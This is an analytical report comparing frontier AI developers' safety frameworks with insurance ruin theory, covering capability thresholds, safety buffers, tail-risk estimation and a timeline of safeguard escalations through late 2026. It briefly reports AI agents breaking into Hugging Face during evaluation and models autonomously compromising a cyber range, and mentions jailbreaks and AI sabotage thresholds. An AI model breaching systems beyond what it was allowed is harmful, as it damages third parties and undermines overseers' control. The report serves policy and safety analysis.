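Of the model's terms, ruin has the clearest counterpart in a safety framework. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability most closely only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. That sounds like a higher bar than OpenAI's, so the same probability of ruin could refer to different levels of harm at the two companies.

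The surplus is harder to match to anything in a safety framework. An insurer can see from its accounts how much closer a bad month has brought it to ruin, but no developer has a comparable figure. Anthropic and Google both assess the risk that remains after their safeguards, though this is a judgement about future danger.

Premium income is the weakest match. Its closest equivalent is probably the routine repair of safeguards, such as blocking a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's restrictions). A positive premium loading would mean that developers repair safeguards faster than attackers break them. Nothing guarantees this, and in the basic model, ruin is eventually certain without a positive loading.

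### What each developer promises

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing protections | Existing misuse filters and security controls, which it promises to maintain or improve | Mostly outside this framework | Company-wide security, background checks and access restrictions |
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical levels in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with some lower tracked levels |
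| Escalation | Stronger safeguards, with a firm promise to delay only in some competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Risk review before release, and recommended security levels |
| Schedule | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Before every covered deployment, sometimes during development | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after important capability gains |
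| Warning short of the threshold | No fixed distance | Work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross | Yes, through alert thresholds |

A triggered protection can become a standing one. Anthropic designed its "ASL-3" safeguards for models that cross a threshold. They include classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Anthropic now promises to keep these protections at least as strong over time, so they set a minimum for later models. In the insurance model, this is equivalent to never withdrawing a top-up.

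OpenAI relies more on triggers. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release and strong security during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development, and its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. OpenAI has therefore committed to a top-up before knowing how large it must be, and to pausing development until it has worked that out.

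OpenAI has since moved towards a standing rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The requirement would apply whatever the capability tests showed. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make it a formal practice.

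Google bases its security recommendations on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for those that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. Google can accept less if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because similar models elsewhere have the same security. The size of this top-up therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

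The conditions on Anthropic's promise to delay are more explicit. The first version of its policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now makes a firm promise to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its automated-research threshold:

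- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

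If a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but an insurer could not count money as capital if a guarantor had only said it would strongly consider providing it.

### How early the alarms sound

Google has the most explicit early warning. For each critical level, it sets an alert threshold meant to signal when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer" and may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. Like the buffer Karnofsky proposed, this one provides lead time but no standing protection.

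A buffer that lasts until the next assessment may still leave too little time to build safeguards. Suppose assessments happen every four months and new safeguards take five months to build. If progress is steady, an alert level set four months' progress short of the danger will give a warning two months early on average, but in the worst case only as the danger arrives. The exposure window therefore averages three months and can last five. To eliminate it, the alert level would have to be nine months' progress short of the danger.

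Delaying the release can close this window for outside users, but not necessarily inside the company. Google requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment. For risks from automated AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Its security conditions do apply to further development.

Capabilities also rise in jumps from one tested model to the next. A new model can pass both the alert level and the dangerous level at once, much as a large loss can take an insurer from above its floor to below zero. If jump sizes are exponentially distributed, the same formula applies. A buffer equal to one average jump fails to give an earlier warning 37% of the time, and one equal to three average jumps fails 5% of the time. Testing halfway through each model's development makes the jumps smaller. If it halves the average jump, the first buffer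 fails only about 14% of the time. Google can assess intermediate versions, and OpenAI promises to select one for testing if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development.

Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about the right distance between current models and a threshold. At the same time, it lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Both reasons are sensible, but uncertainty about the right buffer is an argument for a larger one, and outsiders now have no number to check.

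Under the current schedule, the latest information can also be seven months old if Anthropic's risk reports come six months apart, because each report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. To shorten this gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

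OpenAI uses its High level partly as a warning of the Critical level. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI says that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety and security investments that the Critical level requires. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an escalation that began because the company could not rule out a Critical ability. Escalating on that basis starts the response earlier than waiting for proof would.

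Some thresholds for automated research are designed to trigger only after AI development has sped up. Google's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement requires a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and calls the other, a superhuman research agent, a leading indicator.

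Anthropic's threshold also has two tests: it is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. Anthropic can act when it expects the doubling, before observing it. But it has revised the threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define. Under the July revision, the second test is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. AI could therefore take over much of the research without meeting this test, as long as something else is holding progress back.

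### Twelve companies and the EU code

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the published policies of twelve companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives these counts:

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
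| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

A complete trigger needs all of the last five elements. In METR's lists, we find only six companies that had them all: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. xAI had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but METR does not list it under testing schedules or full-ability tests, and a trigger without these could easily miss the danger.

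The counts show only whether an element is present, not how strong it is. METR also used older texts, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's decision to make its promises to delay conditional on what competitors do.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is an outside standard that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The passage METR quotes requires signatories that define risk tiers to make them measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so at least one alarm always remains untriggered.

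The Code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It does not give a number for the margin, but the margin must suit the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty: a model may improve after its assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full ability, and the safeguards may not work as well as expected.

In the model, the first two allowances trigger the alarm earlier. The third is closer to a standing buffer, because it calls for more protection than the developer's best estimate suggests. A company could satisfy the rule with either kind of margin, but they are not equally good if the alarm might fail. OpenAI's framework already accounts for that possibility by treating every test result as a lower bound on what an AI system can do.

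### Where the match fails

Capital absorbs losses, while safeguards mostly make them rarer or smaller. An escalation therefore changes the arrival rate λ and the distribution of severity, but not the surplus u. This can reduce the probability of ruin far more than adding capital. For the insurer with 15 units of capital, exponential losses and a premium of 1.2, halving the arrival rate lowers the ruin probability from 6.8% to about 0.007%. Achieving the same reduction with capital alone would take nearly 42 more units.

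Much of that gain comes from the premium, which now exceeds expected losses by 140% instead of 20%, and we have seen that premium income has no good counterpart in AI. With heavy tails and a short period, ruin depends almost entirely on a single large loss, so halving the rate of losses only halves the risk of ruin. In that case, halving the size of every loss divides the risk by about 16 if the tail index is 4, but by only 2 if the index is 1. So a developer that expects moderately heavy tails should prefer an escalation that reduces the damage from each incident over one that reduces the number of incidents by the same proportion.

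An unused safety margin is also more wasteful for an AI developer than for an insurer. An insurer that holds ten spare units for five years without a loss still has them at the end, but a developer cannot recover what it spends on running safeguards for a harmless model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. This favours the trigger, provided that the alarm comes before the first serious incident. If the alarm comes later, the larger up-front margin is better, because improving the safeguards does not undo the harm in the way that a top-up restores an insurer's surplus.

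A capability alarm, unlike a surplus alarm, can sound before any loss. This is the strongest argument for the trigger, and it matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, because a surplus alarm gives little warning of a single enormous loss, while a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon could still give warning. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage has this advantage because it applies as soon as it is plausible that AI systems could carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. The advantage disappears if the threshold depends on something that has already happened, as with some of the measures of research speed.

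The basic model holds the rate of losses constant, but it probably also rises with capability. Suppose incidents double in frequency every four months. After a year they are eight times as frequent, so a standing safeguard that stops seven out of eight lets through as many as occurred at the start without it. A fixed margin can't offset this growth for long, so rising danger favours a trigger that a developer can use repeatedly. It also makes each delay more harmful. At this growth rate, a three-month exposure window contains about 30% more incidents than it would at a constant rate, and a year-long window contains more than three times as many.

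Automated research could reverse this argument, because a warning level set a fixed distance below a threshold gives less time when progress is faster. A gap that would take ten months to cross at the 2024 pace would take two months at the speed in OpenAI's Critical definition. If new safeguards still take five months to build, they would be ready three months after the threshold is crossed instead of five months before. For this threshold in particular, rapid progress favours safeguards that are ready in advance.

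Developers' losses are also correlated, while the basic model covers one insurer with independent losses. Several companies may reach the same capability within months of each other, and one jailbreak may work on all of their models. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each developer's alarm has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one model stays under the weaker safeguards. If all five rely on the same flawed test, that chance is only 10%, but all five then fail together. Both cases favour a standing minimum that every developer adopts, because it does not depend on five alarms working, and a large margin at one careful company would achieve much less. Google similarly says its own safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

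Correlation also affects the promises themselves. An insurer's top-up doesn't normally depend on whether its rivals are solvent, but OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only if there is strong evidence that its competitors are already safe. If two close rivals had only that rule, each could wait for evidence that the other was safe, and neither would have to delay. These conditions make triggers less dependable when several developers reach a threshold together, which again favours a standing minimum.

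The last difference is that an insurer's owners lose their own capital, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on the public. In Zhang and colleagues' inspection example, owners do best to watch continuously if ruin costs them 30 times the average loss, but never to inspect if it costs them 10 times. So if ruin costs 30 times the average loss in total but the owners bear only a third of that, they will choose never to inspect, when everyone else would want them to watch continuously.

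The same conflict could affect AI triggers, because the company that pays for the escalation also decides whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. A standing safeguard leaves less room for such judgements, and an outsider can more easily check whether it is in place. This favours the standing margin, unless someone outside the company controls the trigger.

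## Estimating how heavy the tail of AI losses is

The right size for a standing margin depends on the tail index of the losses it has to absorb. If the index is 0.7, making an incident ten times less likely to exceed the margin requires a margin about 27 times as large. If the index is 1 or below, expected losses are infinite and ruin is eventually certain, so a developer would want to know at least whether the index is above 1.

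### Reading the index from the largest losses

The usual method, the Hill estimator, ignores all but the largest losses, because ordinary ones reveal little about the tail. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the formula. Take the k largest losses, from X₁ down to Xₖ. The estimated tail index is

k / [ln(X₁/Xₖ) + ln(X₂/Xₖ) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ)]

The Hill estimator works because, for Pareto losses above any threshold, the logarithm of the ratio of loss to threshold is exponentially distributed, with a mean of one divided by the tail index.

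Suppose a developer has recorded 100 incidents, and the five largest cost $40 million, $20 million, $12 million, $8 million and $5 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the five add up to 4.81, so the estimate is 5/4.81, or 1.04, which is barely high enough for the mean to be finite. A common variant of the formula replaces k with k − 1, because the smallest of the five only sets the threshold. It gives 0.83, which implies an infinite mean. If the worst incident had cost $80 million instead of $40 million, even the first version would give 0.91, and so an infinite mean.

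The estimate also depends on k. If k is small, one or two losses determine the estimate, and if it is large, the estimate includes losses outside the tail. Analysts usually plot the estimate for many values of k and look for where it levels off. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of the data. The plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta levels off near 0.85, but they also mention a set of AT&T share data for which the plot never levels off.

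More data improves the estimate, but slowly. The table shows how often the estimate falls on the wrong side of 1 when losses above the threshold exactly follow a Pareto distribution, which is the best case for this method.

| Losses above the threshold | True index 1.2, estimate below 1 | True index 0.8, estimate above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 28% |
| 20 | 18% | 19% |
| 50 | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |

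If the tail is the top 5% of incidents, the last row requires a record of 2,000 incidents. The indices 1.2 and 0.8 are also fairly far apart. If the true index were 1.05, a 3% error rate would take about 1,500 losses above the threshold.

The average loss on record doesn't show whether the distribution's mean is finite either. As Chen and Wang point out, the average of any recorded set of losses is finite, even if the distribution's mean is not. With an index of 0.8, the typical average doubles each time the record becomes 16 times as long, but a short record gives only one point on that growth curve.

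Real losses have an upper limit, because there is only so much money and only so many people. The average loss is therefore finite, but it depends on where the limit is. For Pareto losses of at least 1 with an index of 0.7, the average is 24 if no loss can exceed 1,000, and 208 if the limit is a million. We can't tell which average is right from a record that contains no losses near the limit.

### Cyber losses

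Published tail indices for cyber losses are mostly below 1. Chen and Wang cite Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020) for a range of 0.6 to 0.7, the same as for nuclear power accidents. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) uses the same cyber figures, but cautions that one can never be sure a real dataset came from an infinite-mean model.

Those figures cover cyber losses in general. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked only at events that hit several organisations at once, which are closer to the harm that a capability threshold for cyberattacks aims to prevent. They used a language model to identify more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The claims didn't give reliable total losses, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for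 the number of claims they had from that year.

The tail index is 0.74. The reported 1.74 is the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher. An event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare but has ten times as many victims, so each tenfold step in size adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected total as the step before it. The expected total is therefore infinite unless something limits how large events can get.

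Henderson and colleagues nevertheless find the result reassuring. The largest event in their data is the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, and they expect one a hundred times as large, costing perhaps $200 billion, about once in 206 years. But the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years. Their model also predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, while their historical comparison list has nine such events between 1998 and 2026, if MOVEit cost $1 billion. They reply that 82% of the losses on that list came before 2005 and that victim numbers are an imperfect guide to cost. Both points are fair, but they are also reasons to distrust the 206-year estimate.

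The mean loss could be finite in money even if the mean number of victims is infinite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger. If total cost grew as the 0.7th power of the number of victims, an index of 0.74 for victims would become 1.06 for cost, and the mean cost would be finite. A lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, also fits the victim counts slightly better than the power law, but the difference is not statistically significant.

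Losses from AI-assisted attacks probably have a similar tail, because the attacks would spread through the same networks and thousands of companies may depend on one AI model, just as they depended on MOVEit. However, the claims data end in 2024, and some of what limited the damage in the past may not work against AI. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, some companies heard the news and switched off their computers before the malware reached them. An attack run by AI agents might reach companies before the news does.

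### Epidemic deaths

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, each with more than 1,000 deaths. Using the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimate a tail index of 0.62, which implies an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, because no disease can kill more people than exist. After adjusting for this limit, they estimate that epidemics above 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record.

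Twenty-five epidemics is a small sample. From the reported standard error, we calculate a 95% range for the index of about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values for which the mean is finite. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalysed the same data, which span 2,500 years, and found that a power-law tail was possible but the evidence was inconclusive. According to *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024), other distributions fit better, including a truncated lognormal with a finite mean and variance.

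Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, use a larger sample from a shorter period, 1600 to 1945. They measure intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) and find a tail index of 0.71. We estimate a 95% range of roughly 0.56 to 0.98 from the 151 epidemics above their threshold. This range narrowly excludes a finite mean, but only if they chose the right family of distributions.

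| | Data | Period | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims in over 150 cyber events | 2020–2024 | 0.74 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths in 72 epidemics | 429 BC–2020 | 0.62 |
| Marani and colleagues | Yearly death rates in epidemics | 1600–1945 | 0.71 |

A pathogen built with a model's help would spread through the same kind of population as a natural one, so these figures are relevant once an outbreak has begun. But an attacker would choose the pathogen and could release it in several cities, so deliberate outbreaks might not include the many small ones found in the natural record. On the other hand, modern medicine might cut off part of the tail. Marani and colleagues' index doesn't reflect this, because they left out every epidemic that vaccines or effective treatments ended.

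Their study also shows how much the risk can change while the tail stays the same. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. Using the same distribution of intensities for both dates, they estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event at the time and is a once-in-400-years event today. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would fall to 127 years. An AI model that made attacks more frequent would raise the risk in the same way, and we could not detect the change from the tail index, even if we estimated the index perfectly.

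### AI incidents

There appears to be no published tail index for AI incidents. The main obstacle to estimating one is that hardly anyone records the size of the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, notes that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs.

Many AI incident records have severity ratings instead of measured losses. The version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) has 1,498 incidents with 30 severity ratings each. These ratings rank incidents, but they don't show whether one step up the scale means twice the harm or a hundred times as much, and the tail index depends on that ratio.

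There are also too few severe cases to estimate the tail well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 and classed 96% as negligible or minor, and only three as "Substantial". The Hill estimator would be almost useless with three observations, even if each had a known cost.

Gaps in reporting also distort estimates of the tail. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the underreporting of AI harms as systemic. If larger incidents are more likely to reach a database, the tail looks heavier than it is. For example, if the chance of a report rises as the 0.2th power of the loss, a true tail index of 1.1 looks like 0.9. If companies keep their worst incidents quiet, the tail looks lighter than it is.

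Some researchers use loss figures from other fields where data on AI losses is missing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, takes its range of severities from cyber incidents and software failures, and states that it doesn't estimate real claim rates for agents. Borrowed figures are reasonable for checking whether a pricing method can handle large losses, but they can't show whether AI losses have the same tail, because using them assumes that the losses are similar.

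### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate this tail, but so far we can learn little about it from their policies. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Several products cover false statements by a model, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. Of the 461 combinations where they could identify a position, 53% were covered, 27% were unclear and 20% were excluded. The 53% is an upper limit because it is based on what insurers advertise, not on their contracts.

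The insurance cover is small compared with the harms described in safety frameworks. Among the specialist insurers, Armilla offers up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay at most 0.05% of a $100 billion loss.

Other insurers are withdrawing cover. Verisk, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Leung and colleagues interpret these exclusions as commercial choices, because other companies sell cover for many of the same threats.

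They make an exception for the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many companies build their own products. If one failed, all of those companies could file claims at once. Leung and colleagues conclude that the losses would not be independent and would have no clear maximum, and they found no product that covers the combined loss across many insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from an AI provider's mistake. Catastrophe bonds don't cover this risk either, because nobody has agreed on an event that should trigger them.

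None of this is a measurement. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the AI products. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two policy years, and Munich Re, which has insured model performance since 2018, doesn't publish its losses on that line.

Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is more likely to give a lower bound on severity than the upper bound that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests it can give. If testers make an agent leak customer records, the worst case is at least that bad, but if they fail, someone with more time or a better model may still succeed.

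### Choosing a buffer from a limited record

A developer has to choose its safeguards anyway. Henkes, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models*, study the equivalent problem for an insurer that has to learn its loss distribution from its own record. If the insurer knew its adjustment coefficient R, Lundberg's bound would give a safe buffer of ln(1/δ)/R for a target ruin probability of δ. Henkes and colleagues prove that using an estimate of R from the record in the same formula misses the target when δ is very small relative to the amount of data.

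The reason is that an insurer can be ruined by two pieces of bad luck together. First its record looks better than the truth, so it chooses too small a buffer, and then the future is bad enough to exhaust that buffer. With n past periods, the probability of ruin by way of a particular record q is roughly

exp(−n[I(q) + R f(q)])

where I(q) measures how unusual the record is, and n f(q) is the buffer that the insurer chooses after seeing it. The record that makes the bracket smallest gives the most likely route to ruin. A slightly flattering record reduces the buffer in proportion to the distortion, but I(q) grows only with the square of the distortion. For a small enough distortion, the first effect is always larger, so the real risk is higher than the insurer intended.

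Henkes and colleagues also derive the smallest safe buffer for several cases. In one, the insurer's net result in each period follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. Suppose its record shows an average gain of one standard deviation per period, and it wants a ruin probability of 1%. Their formula gives these buffers:

| Past periods on record | Buffer, in standard deviations |
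|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3.6 |
| 14 | 5.2 |
| 13 or fewer | No finite buffer is enough |

The theory describes long records, so the figures for short records are only rough. But the problem in the last row is real, because with so few periods the insurer can't rule out that its true average gain is close to zero, in which case almost any buffer would eventually run out. An average gain of one standard deviation is also a very comfortable margin. For results with the mean and variance of our running example with exponential losses, the formula requires about 465 periods before a finite buffer can be enough.

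Everything so far relies on the normal distribution, which rules out very large losses in advance. Henkes and colleagues also consider an insurer that assumes only that R is at least some minimum r. Even a very long and favourable record cannot reduce such an insurer's buffer below the worst case, ln(1/δ)/r. A distribution with a tiny chance of an enormous loss would almost certainly have produced the same record, so the record can't exclude it. To learn anything useful from the data, the insurer needs a second assumption, from outside the record, that limits the tail.

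In a simulation with 50 past periods, the obvious approach fell short of its safety target, the rule based on the normal distribution came close, and the rule with weaker assumptions was more cautious than necessary.

All of these results require light-tailed losses. Heavy tails probably make the situation worse, because adding a tiny heavy-tailed component to any distribution hardly changes the losses we are likely to observe but reduces R to zero. By the same reasoning, no finite buffer is then safe unless there is an outside limit on losses.

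The method averages over all the records an insurer might have had, and a developer should not copy this. If losses have exceeded income so far, the method can set the buffer to zero, because such a record was unlikely for a sound insurer and its low probability counts towards meeting the target. A developer that has had a run of bad incidents still needs protection from future losses, however unlikely the run was.

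A clean record is more common, but it is weak evidence of safety. If incidents overwhelm a developer's safeguards once in 50 years on average, the developer still has a 90% chance of five clean years. Five years without a severe incident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.6 severe incidents a year. A developer with no severe incidents also has no data for the Hill estimator.

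A developer that relaxes its safeguards because nothing serious has happened is acting like the insurer that relies on its estimate of R, and developers with lucky histories will relax the most. Until there is better evidence, it would be prudent to plan for a tail index between 0.6 and 0.75, as in the cyber and epidemic studies. With an index that low, capping the damage from each incident matters more than a larger margin. The developer has to build and test that cap, because it can't infer from years without a serious incident that one exists.

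## Checking how capability triggers have worked so far

A developer that can't measure the tail of its losses can still check whether its capability triggers fire early enough. AI companies have escalated their safeguards several times since May 2025. The dates give a rough idea of how much warning they had, how long the work took and who was already using the models.

| Date | Event | What set it off | Was the model in use? |
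|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out the danger | No, they started with the release |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | It could not rule out the danger | No, they started with the release |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | (A loss, not an escalation) | Under evaluation |
| September 2026 | Anthropic sets a wider margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards | Measured ability | No, it started with the release |
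| By December 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | It could not rule out the danger | Yes, by December |
| November 2026 | Anthropic decides that it has met its automated-research threshold | A forecast | Current models yes, future ones no |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model and pauses general releases | Safeguards below the standard it wanted | No |

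### Two biological alarms in 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help.

Part of the evidence was a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon. According to the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The central estimate was therefore acceptable, and a trigger based on it alone would not have activated. But each average had a margin of error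 of 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. That model came 87 days later. But Anthropic had first promised these safeguards in September 2023, and by January 2025 it had published research on the classifiers they use. The safeguards therefore took between three and twenty months to build, so the explicit warning alone might not have given Anthropic enough time.

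The escalation probably came before the dangerous capability did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic reached this conclusion in September 2026, more than 15 months after the escalation. An earlier model may already have had this capability, so the lead time was anywhere from zero to about 15 months.

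OpenAI's first High rating in biology followed much the same course. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, with the safeguards for a High model. It had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold and called the High rating precautionary. It had warned in February, 142 days before the release, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it repeated the warning in June, 29 days before the release.

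Once the safeguards existed, applying them to another model took little time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic was less cautious about the next threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of that threshold, and did not strengthen the biological safeguards. In May 2025, uncertainty had been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. The uncertainty may have been smaller this time, but the comparison shows that escalation depends heavily on how much doubt a company will accept.

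### Cyber alarms in 2026

For cybersecurity, Anthropic did escalate in September. Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, so the company chose a "wider safety margin" while it worked on more accurate classifiers. A developer can make this kind of top-up quickly because it adjusts an existing safeguard. The inconvenience falls on legitimate users, since the classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests, although Anthropic expected fewer mistaken blocks than when it launched Fable 5.

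OpenAI had a more serious warning. It began to escalate because it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability, and it has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in that area. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of models at this level, so the company presumably judged them adequate when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Outside evidence came later, on 1 December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both models compromised this one without help in every completed run, which the institute considers support for the Critical rating. The tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access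 than intended. The results therefore measure what the models can do but not how well OpenAI's safeguards would stop a user from doing it.

A successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts at that price. An ability that is cheap to use raises both the likely number of incidents and their severity, so each week of delay matters more.

The institute published its results after GPT-6.2 Astra was already public, so they could not have served as the alarm. For these models, protection depended on OpenAI acting on its own doubts before anyone outside the company could confirm them.

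### Anthropic's forecast of faster research

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is harder to judge, because one of its two tests depends on the pace of progress across many models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In the 10 November version, the company reports that it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

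In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

A forecast is the right kind of evidence for an early alarm, because a benchmark trend shows that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. In earlier versions of the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward, and added on 2 November that this had already happened.

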